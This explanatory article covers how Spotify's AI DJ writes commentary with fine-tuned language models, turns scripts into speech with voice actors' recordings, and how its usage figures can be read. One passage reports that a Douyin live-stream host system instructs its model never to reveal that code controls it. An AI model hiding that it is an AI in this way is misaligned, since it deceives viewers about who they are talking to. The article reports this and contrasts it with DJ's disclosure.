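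Italiano said Spotify's whole editorial team had hundreds of people around the world. The team that built DJ was probably much smaller. Ziad Sultan, Spotify's vice president of personalisation, said in Tech Brew's *Spotify’s new AI DJ is bringing the new flavor to your ear* (2023) that it had more than ten people, including the writers' room and the voice specialists. Spotify wouldn't give an exact number.

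The scripts also had to sound like one particular person. Xavier Jernigan, the model for the voice X, carried a notebook to record the phrases he used to greet people and talk about music. He noticed that he often said "bops", "jams" or "bangers", but not "tunes". These notes matter at least as much for writing the scripts as for training the voice, the purpose Tech Brew describes, because text-to-speech software would say "tunes" if the script included it.

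In early user studies, the voice was so realistic that people assumed Spotify had hired somebody to record a radio programme, and did not realise that DJ had chosen the music for them personally. The team had one short opening greeting to explain this, and used further studies to settle its wording and length. In the launch version, X calls himself the listener's "own personal AI DJ".

### OpenAI's part at launch

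When Spotify launched DJ, it said it had given OpenAI's technology to its music editors. This suggests that the technology helped editors produce commentary, and was not a chatbot that talked to listeners unsupervised. An editor could have used it to draft many short remarks and discard the bad ones, though Spotify didn't describe the process in that much detail.

Emily Galloway of Spotify said in *Spotify ai dj beta announcement custom playlist feature personalized* that the beta had "a high element of human touch" to keep the commentary accurate, culturally relevant and in character. The reporter guessed that DJ adapted some stock phrases to the next songs and had only limited freedom to improvise. Spotify didn't confirm this, but it is plausible for the first version, since editors can check a stock phrase once and reuse it thousands of times.

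Spotify credited OpenAI again in May 2023, when DJ reached the United Kingdom and Ireland. From August 2023 onwards, Spotify referred only to "generative AI" in its DJ announcements. This omission doesn't prove that Spotify had stopped using OpenAI's technology, and the date of any switch is unknown. By the end of 2024, Spotify was describing a system based on another company's models.

### The move to Llama

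In December 2024, Spotify Research explained in the post "Contextualized Recommendations Through Personalized Narratives using LLMs" how Spotify had adapted Meta's Llama models to write about music. Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024) confirmed that the work included DJ's commentary in English and Spanish.

The fullest account of the method is ZenML's *LLM-Powered Personalized Music Recommendations and AI DJ Commentary*, a summary of Spotify's post. Spotify wanted a model that already had broad knowledge of music, podcasts and audiobooks, could handle many kinds of task and had safeguards against harmful output. It also wanted a model used by many outside developers, whose tools and improvements it could adopt. Llama did best overall, though Spotify kept using other models too.

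The same project produced short written explanations for recommendations, such as one that calls a single by the band Dead Rabbitts "a metalcore adrenaline rush". Spotify first gave unmodified models an instruction, sometimes with a few examples. The models credited work to the wrong artists, made other factual errors and varied in tone.

Editors then wrote "golden examples" of good explanations for the model and gave feedback on its attempts. Engineers rewrote the prompts and tested the model on situations designed to provoke mistakes. ZenML reports these steps for the written explanations, but Meta attributes them to the whole project, so they probably apply to DJ too.

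Golden examples can be used in a prompt or for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a particular task. Each example pairs an input with the text an editor would want. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that text more likely. With enough examples, the model can write in a similar way about artists the examples didn't include.

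Spotify also trained models on people's preferences. One of the methods it used was direct preference optimisation, in which each training example contains two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which is better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the other. This is useful for commentary because an editor can often tell which of two remarks sounds more natural without being able to write a rule for it.

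Editors couldn't write all the training examples by hand, so Spotify combined their work with existing internal examples and text from larger language models. Spotify compared several systems and found that small, fine-tuned Llama models wrote DJ commentary about as well as the best alternatives, at lower cost and with shorter delays. That is Spotify's own judgement, and ZenML gives no scores for the commentary.

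### What improved by up to 14%

Spotify reported that fine-tuning improved Llama's performance by up to 14%. According to ZenML, Spotify trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on ten Spotify-specific tasks together and compared it with the unmodified version. ZenML describes this work as going beyond the written explanations and DJ, so the 14% figure is not a measure of DJ's commentary.

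The ten tasks may have included some commentary, but ZenML doesn't list them. "Up to" means 14% was the best result, not the average. The figure could be relative, which would raise a score of 50 to 57, or in percentage points, which would raise it to 64.

Training a model on a few tasks can weaken its general ability, so Spotify also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to law. The score barely changed. The results are good evidence that one small model can learn several Spotify tasks at once, but they don't show that DJ's remarks became 14% more accurate or more enjoyable.

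### What has changed since 2024

Spotify described its newer systems in a 2026 conference session, Google Cloud's *Scaling open LLMs*. According to ZenML's summary of the talk, *Scaling LLM Inference with Multi-Accelerator Strategy for Recommendations and Safety* (2026), DJ used vLLM, free software that runs language models efficiently for many users at once. Spotify, which had already praised vLLM in 2024, also saved computing power by reusing work on the parts of a prompt that stay the same and by storing a model's numbers less precisely.

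By 2026 Spotify had also tested DJ on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The TPUs responded quickly enough and could save about 30% compared with the graphics chips Spotify was using. Spotify screens both listeners' requests and DJ's replies for unsafe or unsuitable content. Safety checks across the app often have to finish in under 40 milliseconds so that people don't notice a delay.

Two changes to DJ have made its commentary harder to write. DJ now has to acknowledge requests, in wording that scriptwriters could not have fully anticipated. It also needs scripts in six languages, whereas the Llama work Meta described covered only English and Spanish.

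The model that writes the commentary now isn't publicly known. ZenML reports that Spotify often builds a first version with a model from OpenAI or Google, then moves to an open model that it can fine-tune on its own data. DJ's change from OpenAI to Llama fits this pattern. Spotify has since adapted Google's open Gemma models for safety checks, but that doesn't show that Gemma writes DJ's commentary.

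### From facts to a finished remark

Suppose DJ has chosen song B, the quiet folk song from the earlier example. Call it "Harbour Road", by an invented singer named Mara Quill. The software might give the language model this information:

| Input | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | "Harbour Road" is the first single from Quill's second album, due on 4 December |
| Editor's note | Quill wrote the song while working nights on a ferry |
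| Listening history | 31 plays of songs from Quill's first album in March 2024, none since |
| Instructions | Two friendly sentences, with no guesses about the listener's life |

The finished remark could be: "You played Mara Quill's first album a lot in March 2024. Her second is out on 4 December, and she wrote this song while working nights on a ferry." Reading it aloud takes about 12 seconds.

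Spotify hasn't published DJ's prompts, but its *Inside the Archive* (2026) describes similar ones for Wrapped Archive, which wrote short reports about notable days in people's 2025 listening. One part of the prompt set the tone and required the model to base every observation on real listening data. The other supplied the day's listening records, the listener's country and some statistics. Software calculated the statistics beforehand because language models are bad at arithmetic. In the Quill example, giving the model the total of 31 plays would be safer than giving it a list to count.

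The model might invent a fact for the remark, perhaps by calling Quill Cornish because the song mentions a harbour. A second language model could catch this by comparing the script with the inputs. But the inputs could also be wrong. If the catalogue had confused two singers called Mara Quill, the ferry story might belong to the other one, and the comparison would miss the error because the script would match the inputs.

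Wrapped Archive had an error of this second kind. A time-zone bug sometimes picked the wrong day as the one when a listener discovered the most artists, and the model confidently wrote a report with the wrong number of discoveries. Spotify found the error during its checks, corrected the data and replaced the affected reports. It had used larger language models to grade about 165,000 of the 1.4 billion reports, or roughly one in 8,500, for accuracy, safety, tone and formatting.

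Spotify had time to do this because it generated every report before releasing any. DJ can prepare some remarks in advance, but not its reply to a new request. Prepared remarks can also go out of date. If Quill's record label delayed the album until January, a script written in November would give the wrong date.

The model is most likely to use stock phrases when it has little information. Without the editor's note and the listening history, it might write, "Here's a hidden gem I think you'll love", which could introduce almost any song. Golden examples that are too similar could also lead to stock phrases. For Wrapped Archive, Spotify included the listener's earlier reports in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating itself. Its engineers also found that adding more instructions made the writing less creative, so a long list of banned phrases might not help much.

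The model could also draw a wrong conclusion about taste from the listening history. It might turn 31 plays into "You're a huge folk fan", although the listener hasn't played Quill since March 2024. The plays might have come from a visiting friend or an album left on overnight. The finished remark avoids this mistake by mentioning what the listener's account played without giving a reason.

### When the voice speaks

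Spotify hasn't published a rule for when DJ talks. In the Daily Emerald's *Have we really hit a point where music is a chore?*, a campus radio presenter describes hearing roughly five songs with a shared mood or theme before the voice returned. DJ therefore seems to talk mainly when the music is about to change, which is when an explanation is most useful.

The time available to write commentary varies widely. Five songs of three and a half minutes last more than 17 minutes, which is plenty of time to prepare the next remark. But a listener who presses a button or makes a request expects a response within a few seconds.

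Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DLIOS*, describe a system with a published timetable. It provides an automated host for music live streams on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and it speaks four times during every song:

| Progress through the song | Time in a four-minute song | What the host talks about |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0:00 | A greeting, or a link from the previous song |
| 15–25% | 0:36–1:00 | An imagined scene from ordinary life, inspired by the lyrics |
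| 45–55% | 1:48–2:12 | The song's era or how somebody made it |
| 85–95% | 3:24–3:48 | A closing thought and a question for viewers |

At each point, the software fills a template with the song's details, sends it to a language model and passes the answer to a text-to-speech system. In tests with 500 songs, the model wrote at least 95% of each type of remark in under two seconds, and generating the speech usually took less than half a second more. The music gets quieter while the host talks.

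On this timetable, the three-hour dinner party described earlier would include about 200 remarks, compared with about a dozen from DJ. Frequent talk makes more sense on a live stream, where viewers watch a host who wants them to comment and send gifts. Certain words in a viewer's comment can interrupt the timetable, at most once every 30 seconds.

Wen and colleagues deliberately make the second remark in each song fictional. For one of their hosts, an invented singer-songwriter called Suwan Li, they instruct the language model never to reveal that code controls it. By contrast, DJ tells listeners in its introduction that it is an AI, and Spotify says the commentary should be accurate.

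### Errors in the commentary

Few verified examples of false statements by DJ have been published. The New Yorker writer Kelefa Sanneh reported the best-documented odd remark. He told Michigan Public that DJ had introduced some songs as music that many people apparently consider good for cleaning the house. It then played songs including Shakira's "Si Te Vas" and Celine Dion's version of "River Deep, Mountain High", which left Sanneh wondering whether people really clean to Celine Dion.

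The remark was a poor introduction because it described what strangers supposedly do and gave Sanneh no reason to think the songs would suit him. It may still have been true, since DJ originally took many of its songs from existing playlists, and enough people might have put both tracks on playlists for housework.

Evidence of errors is clearer for a different Spotify product, the AI podcast that accompanied Wrapped in 2024, in which two synthetic hosts discussed each user's year in music. According to the journalism magazine CJR, some users complained on social media that the hosts got basic facts wrong and mispronounced artists' names. Spotify made the podcast with Google's NotebookLM, not with the Llama system it described for DJ, so the complaints aren't evidence of how often DJ makes mistakes.

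Deezer, which has used a language model to caption its personalised playlists since late 2025, faces the same risk. *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (2026) calls hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, an inherent risk and stresses the need for thorough checks.

Errors in DJ's commentary are harder for outsiders to find than errors in captions, because listeners hear a remark once, often while doing something else, and few other people hear the same one. Users can reread a caption or take a screenshot of it. The small number of published errors is therefore weak evidence that DJ's commentary is accurate.

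## How written commentary becomes a spoken voice

Text-to-speech software reads DJ's finished scripts aloud. It works out how to pronounce each word, how long to spend on it and where the voice should rise or fall, then produces the sound. Spotify hasn't published the details of its system, so the steps below describe text-to-speech software in general.

### From a sentence to sound

The software first spells out anything that isn't an ordinary word. The invented remark about the folk singer Mara Quill includes the words "Her second is out on 4 December". An American voice such as X would normally say the date as "December fourth", and a British one as "the fourth of December". The right wording also depends on context. The year 2024 is "twenty twenty-four", but 2024 plays are "two thousand and twenty-four".

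The software then converts the words into phonemes, the separate sounds of a language. "Fourth" has four phonemes in most American accents and three in most accents in England, which drop the "r". A pronunciation dictionary covers common words, and a model predicts the rest from their spelling. The name "Quill" is easy because it is also an ordinary word, but "Mara" could rhyme with "Sarah" or begin like "mark". Some words have two pronunciations, such as "live" in "a live album" and "they live in Leeds", and the software uses the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

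Next come timing, pitch and loudness. "Second" needs the most emphasis here because it contrasts with Quill's first album, which the voice has just mentioned. With invented numbers, X might say the words like this:

| Part of the sentence | Length | Average pitch | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her | 0.15 seconds | 105 Hz | Quick and light |
| second | 0.50 seconds | 150 Hz | Stressed, for the contrast |
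| is out on | 0.65 seconds | 115 Hz | Back to normal |
| December fourth | 1.10 seconds | 120 Hz | Slight rise, because the sentence continues |
| Comma | 0.30 seconds | none | A pause or a breath |

Stressing "out" instead would make it sound as if somebody had doubted that the album was finished.

Many systems then produce a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each frequency over time. With one column for every hundredth of a second, these 2.7 seconds need 270 columns. Another model, called a vocoder, turns the chart into a waveform, a list of numbers that control how a loudspeaker moves. A common rate for synthetic speech is 24,000 numbers a second, which makes this list 64,800 numbers long.

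Many newer systems combine most of these steps. They represent short slices of sound as codes, much as semantic IDs represent songs, and a language model predicts the codes one by one from the script. The model learns rhythm and emphasis from recordings, so engineers don't have to build a separate component for each. But it can skip or repeat words. Spotify hasn't said which design DJ uses.

### How one system can speak in several voices

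A text-to-speech model learns from recordings paired with transcripts. During training, it predicts how a transcript should sound. The training software compares the prediction with the real recording and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. With enough examples, the model can generate speech for sentences the speaker never recorded.

Engineers can train one model on many speakers and give it an embedding of the desired voice along with each script. This is usually cheaper than training a separate model for every voice, which takes a lot of recording. If the software swaps Nell's embedding for Sam's, the same sentence comes out in Sam's voice. To add a voice, engineers can fine-tune the shared model on new recordings. Some recent systems need only a few seconds of sample audio. Engineers can also create a voice that belongs to no real person by choosing an embedding that lies between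 those of several real speakers.

Xavier Jernigan, the model for X, said that DJ's voice was "all trained on me", whereas other voice models tend to use the shared approach of training on many voices and adding a layer on top. He was speaking to CNBC Make It, in an interview NBC Philadelphia reprinted as *Meet ‘X,' the human voice behind Spotify's AI DJ*. Jernigan is a performer, not an engineer, so he may have been simplifying. If he was right, the method would be expensive to repeat for every new voice.

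### What Spotify bought with Sonantic

Spotify bought Sonantic, a voice company co-founded by Zeena Qureshi and John Flynn, in the summer of 2022 for a reported sum of about $95 million, according to Tech Brew. When it announced the purchase, Spotify suggested it could use synthetic speech to tell people about upcoming recommendations when they weren't looking at their screens, which is close to what DJ later did.

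Sonantic specialised in emotional speech. Qureshi, who became a product director at Spotify, said DJ's voice incorporates pacing, projection, emotion and emphasis. Pacing and emphasis correspond roughly to the lengths and pitches in the table. Projection is how far a speaker seems to be sending their voice, such as across a room or just to the person beside them. Emotion affects several qualities at once, since excited people tend to speak faster, higher and louder. Qureshi didn't say whether Spotify's writers can set these traits for each sentence or whether the software infers them from the script.

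Ziad Sultan of Spotify told Tech Brew that Sonantic's team worked with Jernigan in the studio and mapped his recordings to emotions to find where he tends to breathe and how he sounds when excited. A model trained on labels like these can learn how calm and excited readings of the same words differ.

### How Xavier Jernigan became X

DJ's design lead writes in *Spotify AI DJ* that early versions used a traditional text-to-speech voice, which felt "bland and mechanical". The team wanted a host whose taste listeners would trust. Jernigan had already done a similar job on Spotify's morning show, and he told Boardroom in *Spotify’s AI DJ X on the Human Side of Artificial Intelligence* that the prototype's voice kept reminding people of him. In The Source's *Spotify’s Xavier “X” Jernigan Talks AI DJ, the Streaming Giant’s New Feature*, he recalled hearing that his was the only name on the list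 of candidates.

Jernigan joined the project about eight months before the February 2023 launch and was in the studio the week after the first conversation. The team also isolated his voice from nearly 300 episodes of the morning show and used the audio for training, according to CNBC Make It. A personal blog post, *A brief note on Spotify’s AI DJ* (2023), mentions only "a few hours" of recordings. That might refer to the studio sessions alone, because even ten minutes of Jernigan per episode would come to about 50 hours.

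Podcasts capture how somebody talks naturally, but the speech is often untidy. In the studio, Jernigan read scripts as himself and had to speak precisely. He told CNBC Make It that the model had to learn how he sounds at a comma, a pause or a full stop. If he dropped the "t" at the end of a word, the model could learn to drop it too. He also had to avoid sounding like a newsreader, so he imagined himself in a car, choosing music for the driver.

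The first version of the voice sounded so much like Jernigan that he thought Spotify had sent him a recording of himself. Spotify released a later version after several more rounds of work. Jernigan told Boardroom that he still often returns to the studio to record different tones, pauses and speech patterns, especially now that listeners can make requests. A reply to a request needs a different delivery from an introduction to five songs.

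### How Spotify chose Livi

For the Spanish voice, Spotify held what it called an extensive international casting call and tested voices on users. It chose Olivia Quiroz Roa, who was already a senior music editor at the company. Testers found her relatable and said hearing her was like getting recommendations from a friend. She told Axios that she pictured herself talking to friends while recording.

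Spotify didn't say how many people auditioned, how many listeners took part in the tests or where they lived. The results suggest that testers preferred Quiroz Roa to the other candidates, but they don't show that listeners in Spain or Argentina were happy with a Mexican voice, particularly if most of the testers were Mexican.

### Who is behind the nine new voices

Spotify hasn't said whose voices the nine new ones are. When it introduced X and Livi, it named the person behind each voice and described their job. In its November 2026 announcement of the new voices, it gave only first names, accents and character sketches.

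The new voices seem most likely to belong to hired performers, rather than to Spotify employees or to no real person. Spotify also named no performers in May 2026, when it said it had created the French, German, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese "personas" with local teams. The Next Web reported more than 100 auditions for those four voices, which implies that real people recorded them, and Spotify had little obvious reason to change its method six months later. If the new voices belonged to its own music experts, Spotify would probably have mentioned it, as it did with X and Livi.

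The voices could still be wholly synthetic. Spotify could have blended several speakers' voices to get Casey's slight drawl or Nell's slower delivery, though it would have needed recordings of people with the right accents.

Not naming the performers helps Spotify because few listeners will know if, for example, the performer behind Declan stops working with the company. Livi, by contrast, shared a name and a public identity with Quiroz Roa, who left Spotify while DJ was still using the voice.

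### Consent and pay

Jernigan clearly agreed to become X. He called it "a legacy project" at a New York event covered by Axios (2024). He told CNBC Make It he liked that Spotify proposed a partnership based on his personality as well as his voice. He later told Boardroom that DJ had created more opportunity for him instead of taking it away, and that his job title had changed to "AI DJ X".

The interviews don't cover whether Jernigan, a full-time employee, gets anything beyond his salary for the use of his voice, or what would happen to X if he left. He expects the voice to outlive him, so someone may have to decide what it can say after his death.

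Quiroz Roa recorded her voice for Spotify and helped promote Livi in 2024, which is good evidence that she consented at the time. Spotify hasn't said whether her agreement covered the months after she left the company.

*A brief note on Spotify's AI DJ* reports that Sonantic originally paid voice actors each time somebody used their voice model. This account is secondhand and describes Sonantic's business before DJ, and it doesn't show that Spotify kept the arrangement. Payment for each use would be worth far more to a performer who voices DJ than a single fee, because the software can produce any number of remarks from one set of recordings.

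Spotify hasn't announced the terms of consent or the pay for the nine new voices. Performers have become more worried about both. The Irish Times' *Derry Girls stars Siobhán McSweeney and Nicola Coughlan back campaign to curb AI voice-cloning* (2026) reports that artificial copies of people's voices are becoming more common online and in advertising, and are harming artists' livelihoods. The article isn't about Spotify, and a performer who knowingly records for DJ is in a better position than one whose voice a company copies without asking. Spotify has been more open with songwriters. When it announced a deal with the music publisher Kobalt over fan-made remixes, it said the agreement was based on "consent, credit, and compensation".

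### Sound, accent and choice of words

A DJ's personality is made up of its sound, its accent and its choice of words. The sound includes pitch, speed and warmth. The accent determines how the DJ pronounces words, such as whether it sounds the "r" in "fourth". The choice of words comes from the script, so changing the voice model doesn't affect it.

With X, all three come largely from Jernigan, who told The Source that the word choices were his own and that he really does introduce himself by saying his friends call him X. Livi kept her Mexican accent, while Spotify's writers worked on wording for other Spanish-speaking countries.

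The nine new voices differ in sound and have several accents. It isn't known whether they also differ in wording, apart from presumably using their own names. Spotify's descriptions of the voices suggest that some should. It describes Fabi as witty, for example, which depends on the script as well as on how the voice sounds. If all the English voices read lines written for X, Nell, the mellow British voice, would call songs "bops" and "bangers".

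Spotify could give each voice its own style with little effort by adding a short character description to the language model's instructions. Listeners could look for differences in style by playing similar music with two voices, but they would need to hear many remarks, because a language model can word the same fact differently each time.

Wit would also be a change from DJ's original design. The design lead's team settled on a character who was light-hearted, knowledgeable, extroverted, inclusive and humble. The team rejected "funny" and "amusing" because a DJ whose jokes fail is worse than one who doesn't joke. It also rejected "opinionated", preferring a guide to a critic. Spotify may now trust its language models with jokes, or "witty" may just be a lively way to advertise a voice.

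### Mispronounced names and stereotyped accents

Artists' names are some of the hardest words for DJ to pronounce. SZA is pronounced "sizza", but MGMT is read as four separate letters. Sade is pronounced roughly "shah-day", which few English speakers would guess from the spelling.

DJ can't avoid such names. The original script for X's introduction had a gap for the listener's favourite artist, and in the version Gizmodo heard, the software filled it with the Lijadu Sisters, a Nigerian duo. Jernigan could have recorded the rest of the introduction himself, but he couldn't have recorded every name that might go in the gap.

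The usual remedy is to add difficult names to the pronunciation dictionary. But one entry per name may not be enough for a feature with six languages and several accents. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether Fabi should say "Taylor Swift" as an American would or as most people in Mexico City would.

The clearest evidence of mispronounced names still comes from complaints about Spotify's 2024 Wrapped podcast, a separate product made with Google's software. Users also complained that its hosts sounded slightly sarcastic, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. That tone is a fault of pitch and timing, which can spoil a remark even when the words are correct.

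Accents also raise the concern that a company may imitate a group of people without involving them. *A brief note on Spotify’s AI DJ* describes expecting to find that Spotify had built X from recordings of Black radio presenters without permission, and being pleasantly surprised that the voice belonged to a named employee. Gizmodo described the choice of a person of colour as almost certainly a deliberate corporate strategy, but a fitting one because modern DJ culture came out of the Black community. Jernigan told Boardroom that it was powerful for so many listeners to be comfortable inviting a Black man into their homes.

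X is fairly hard to call a caricature because Jernigan performs as himself and helped choose the words. The public can't tell whether the same is true of Nisha, the only Indian voice, or Lane, the only voice Spotify describes as Southern. An accent alone isn't a stereotype, so the greater risk is probably in the scripts, for example if Lane said "y'all" in every remark.

### What listeners are told about the voice

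X says "Yeah, I'm an AI" within the first few sentences of its introduction, in the script published by the design lead. Spotify had a commercial reason to be open about this, because early testers who thought X was a recorded presenter had missed DJ's main attraction, which is that it chooses music for each listener.

Spotify's November 2026 announcement calls the new voices "your new DJs" and gives them personalities, but doesn't describe them as AI-generated. Spotify also hasn't said whether each new voice introduces itself as an AI, as X did. Long-standing users probably already know the voices are AI-generated. A first-time user with Declan's voice and the commentary off might hear only a few brief acknowledgements, which leave little room to explain this.

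## Who listens to DJ, and whether the talk helps

In spring 2026 Spotify said that 94 million Premium subscribers had used DJ at least once since its launch. Spotify hasn't said how many people listen in a typical week or month, and its announcements of the total don't break the audience down by age, country or language.

### Where the 94 million figure comes from

One report on the November 2026 update said DJ had more than 94 million users, crediting the figure to TechCrunch, a technology news site. The figure isn't in Spotify's written announcement and is at least six months older than the update. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, gave it to investors on 28 April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify Co-CEOs outline AI ambitions and more on Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). The article says DJ is "now used by" 94 million subscribers, which sounds like a count of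 current users.

Spotify's wording suggests that its figure for DJ users is an all-time total. In its announcement of four new languages on 7 May, Spotify wrote that DJ had shaped listening for 94 million Premium users "since launching in 2023". In February, Söderström had told investors that about 90 million subscribers "have used" DJ "so far", according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 Spotify Technology SA Earnings Call*. The total presumably still includes people who tried DJ briefly and later cancelled Premium.

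Spotify hasn't said how much someone has to listen to DJ to be counted as a user. Its counts for other features suggest a little use may be enough. Music Business Worldwide reported that Song DNA, another Spotify feature, had reached 52 million users four weeks after its release, more than half the number DJ had reached in three years.

Söderström also said in February that people had listened to DJ for over 4 billion hours. Divided among 90 million people, that is about 44 hours each over three years, or a little more than an hour a month. Most people probably listened for much less, because a small share of heavy users tends to account for much of the use of any Spotify feature, as co-chief executive Alex Norström told investors that summer.

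The hours also suggest that most of the 90 million people in Spotify's total are not regular listeners. If all of them had used DJ for one hour a week throughout those three years, they would have listened for about 14 billion hours, rather than 4 billion. At that rate, about 26 million people would account for the 4 billion hours. This is not an estimate of DJ's weekly listeners, because the audience grew over time and some people listen for much longer than an hour.

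### Why 31% is not DJ's share of subscribers

Spotify had 306 million Premium subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%* (Cobb, 2026) and *Spotify Q3 2026* (Houghton, 2026). That fits the company's own counts of 293 million for the first quarter and 300 million for the second.

Dividing 94 million by 306 million gives about 31%, but the share of subscribers who use DJ is probably lower, because the 94 million likely includes people who no longer subscribe. The two figures are also about six months apart, but this makes little difference, since using the first quarter's 293 million subscribers gives 32%.

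But among subscribers who could use DJ at that point, the share who had tried it may well have been higher than 32%, because the 306 million includes subscribers in countries without DJ. When Söderström gave the 94 million figure, DJ hadn't yet reached France, Germany, Italy or Brazil. After the May 2026 expansion, Spotify said DJ was available in over 75 of the 184 markets where it operates.

Spotify has given a more useful figure for Prompted Playlist, which builds playlists from detailed written requests. Norström said that about 14 million of the first 100 million people offered the feature were already using it. Spotify hasn't published the share of people offered DJ who use it.

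Norström also said on the same call that roughly a quarter of active users use "AI-powered experiences like DJ", according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Spotify Technology SA Earnings Call*. He was almost certainly counting several features together. Spotify then had 777 million monthly users, free and paid, so a quarter would be about 194 million, more than twice the number who had ever used DJ as of a few months earlier.

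### What "80% week after week" could mean

In its November 2026 announcement, Spotify said that 80% of listeners come back to DJ "week after week". It gave no definition, dates or sample.

The most natural reading is that 80% of the people who listen in one week listen again the next. Suppose 100 people use DJ this week, and each has an independent 80% chance of returning in any following week. The number who have listened every week then falls quickly:

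| Week | Calculation | Listened every week so far |
|---|---|---|
| This week | | 100 |
| 1 week later | 100 × 0.8 | 80 |
| 2 weeks later | 80 × 0.8 | 64 |
| 3 weeks later | 64 × 0.8 | 51 |
| 4 weeks later | 51.2 × 0.8 | 41 |

Only 41 of the 100 would listen in each of the next four weeks. Some of the other 59 would miss a week and then come back.

Real listeners differ from one another more than this. At the other extreme, 80 of the 100 might return every week and the other 20 might never return. The return rate after one week would still be 80%, but 80 people would listen in all four weeks instead of 41. The true number is probably between 41 and 80, because most features have both regular and occasional users.

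Spotify might have meant something weaker, such as that 80% of listeners come back in at least one later week. That would include someone who used DJ in January and again in June. A much stronger reading is that 80% of everyone who has ever tried DJ listens every week, which would be about 75 million people. At an hour a week each, they would listen for 4 billion hours in about a year, but DJ took three years to reach that total. The stronger reading is therefore unlikely, though the audience's growth makes it possible.

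On the natural reading of the 80% figure, people who tried DJ once and gave up barely affect it, because they count only in the week they tried it. DJ could therefore have very loyal listeners even if it disappointed most people who tried it.

### The first eight days

The figures Spotify published in March 2023 are older, but Spotify specified their sample and dates. They cover Premium users on mobile devices in the United States and Canada from 22 February to 1 March. On days when people used DJ, they spent 25% of their listening time with it. More than half of first-time listeners came back the next day.

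People spent 25% of their listening time with DJ on days when they used it. The figure leaves out days when they didn't, so DJ's share of all their listening was lower. It also doesn't show whether DJ made people listen for longer, since they might otherwise have spent that time on Discover Weekly.

Both results come from the first eight days of a heavily publicised feature, when many people were trying it out of curiosity, so they can't show whether DJ has become more or less popular since. Returning the next day is a stricter measure than returning the next week, so the change from "more than half" in 2023 to 80% in 2026 isn't evidence of growing loyalty.

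### Spotify's case that commentary reduces skipping

None of these figures separates the effect of the talk from that of the songs, but Spotify has said elsewhere that the talk helps. In March 2023 its design lead Emily Galloway said that listeners who hear commentary with their recommendations are more willing to play a song they might otherwise have skipped. Xavier Jernigan, the model for the voice X, told Michigan Public in 2024 that Spotify's data showed people are less likely to skip a song when they have heard a story about it and know why DJ chose it. He said the company's research also suggested that the voice helps people discover new or forgotten music and so listen for longer.

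Spotify declined to share that research. Outsiders therefore don't know how large the effect is, how many people Spotify studied or what it compared.

The idea itself is plausible. In the earlier example, DJ plays "Harbour Road" by the invented folk singer Mara Quill. A listener who doesn't know the song might skip it after ten seconds, but might be curious enough to wait for the chorus if the voice has just said that Quill wrote it while working nights on a ferry.

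But the result would be misleading if Spotify compared songs that follow a remark with songs later in the same group. DJ's designers chose the order of songs deliberately, so the first song after a remark may be a safer choice than the later ones. A convincing comparison needs the same kinds of song, with and without a remark, played to similar listeners. Spotify runs experiments like this on other features and may have done so for DJ.

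Michigan Public's interviews also include two explanations of why the talk might work. Jernigan credited the stories and the reasons for each choice. If those are what help, a written note on the screen might work nearly as well. Ziad Sultan, also of Spotify, credited the realistic, warm voice, which he said makes people want to follow its recommendations. His explanation implies that the nine new voices could matter more than what they say.

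Skipping is also an imperfect measure of enjoyment, because a driver may let a dull song play when the phone is out of reach. Spotify still has commercial reasons to care about listening time. Norström told investors in April that personalisation and engagement are the best available signs of whether subscribers will stay.

### The fourfold increase in engagement

Meta reported in December 2024 that, in Spotify's work with Meta's Llama models, people were four times more likely to engage with a creator's content when Spotify explained the recommendation. This is the largest figure in Spotify's favour, but ZenML gives it as "up to" four times, so the usual effect may have been smaller.

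The comparison was apparently between recommendations with and without a short written explanation. *Contextualized Recommendations*, a set of online notes on Spotify's research post, says that users had traditionally judged a new recommendation by its cover art alone, and that Spotify wanted to add a one-line reason. The same project produced DJ's commentary, but the fourfold figure doesn't measure DJ.

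Neither Meta nor ZenML gives the starting rate. If adding an explanation raised the number of people who played an unfamiliar recommendation from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100, engagement would have quadrupled, but 96 in 100 would still have ignored it. A fourfold increase is only possible when the starting rate is 25% or less. DJ's songs start playing automatically, so the share of songs that people begin to hear is already close to 100% and can't rise fourfold.

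### Deezer's experiment with playlist captions

Deezer has published a better-documented experiment on its Daily Mix, a set of five personalised playlists of fifty songs each, refreshed every day. Until 2025 each playlist had a generic "Daily" title, a picture combining two album covers and a short list of artists. Deezer then used a language model to write more descriptive titles, such as "Indie Folk", or "Clair Obscur" for music from the video game of that name.

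In September and October 2025 Deezer ran an A/B test on millions of users. It showed the new captions to a randomly selected group and kept the old presentation for a control group. The same software chose the playlists for both. *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* gives three results:

| Measure | Share of users who… | Relative increase with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | played a recommended playlist at least once | 24.9% |
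| Reconnection | listened in at least three different weeks | 16.9% |
| Satisfaction | saved songs, or listened for a long time with few skips | 11.5% |

Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the captions. But Deezer published only relative increases, so a 24.9% increase in adoption could mean a rise from 20% of users to 25%, or from 4% to 5%.

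Satisfaction rose much less than adoption. If Deezer calculated both measures as shares of all users in each group, as its definitions suggest, the captions were better at getting people to start a playlist than at making them like it. For example, if 200 of 1,000 users shown the old titles played a playlist and 100 ended up satisfied, then about 250 of 1,000 users shown captions would play one and about 112 would end up satisfied.

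This is good evidence that words can change how people respond to recommended music, but only indirect evidence about speech. People read a caption before deciding what to play and can easily ignore it, whereas DJ's voice takes up time between songs after the listener has pressed play. Deezer's captions were limited to 16 characters, while the invented remark about Quill takes about 12 seconds to hear. Unlike a caption such as "Indie Folk" on a phone, a spoken remark can also interrupt a conversation at dinner.

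The old titles were also unusually easy to improve on, because people learned almost nothing from "Daily". Even without commentary, DJ shows each song's title and artist on the screen, so the voice has less to add.

### The case against the talk

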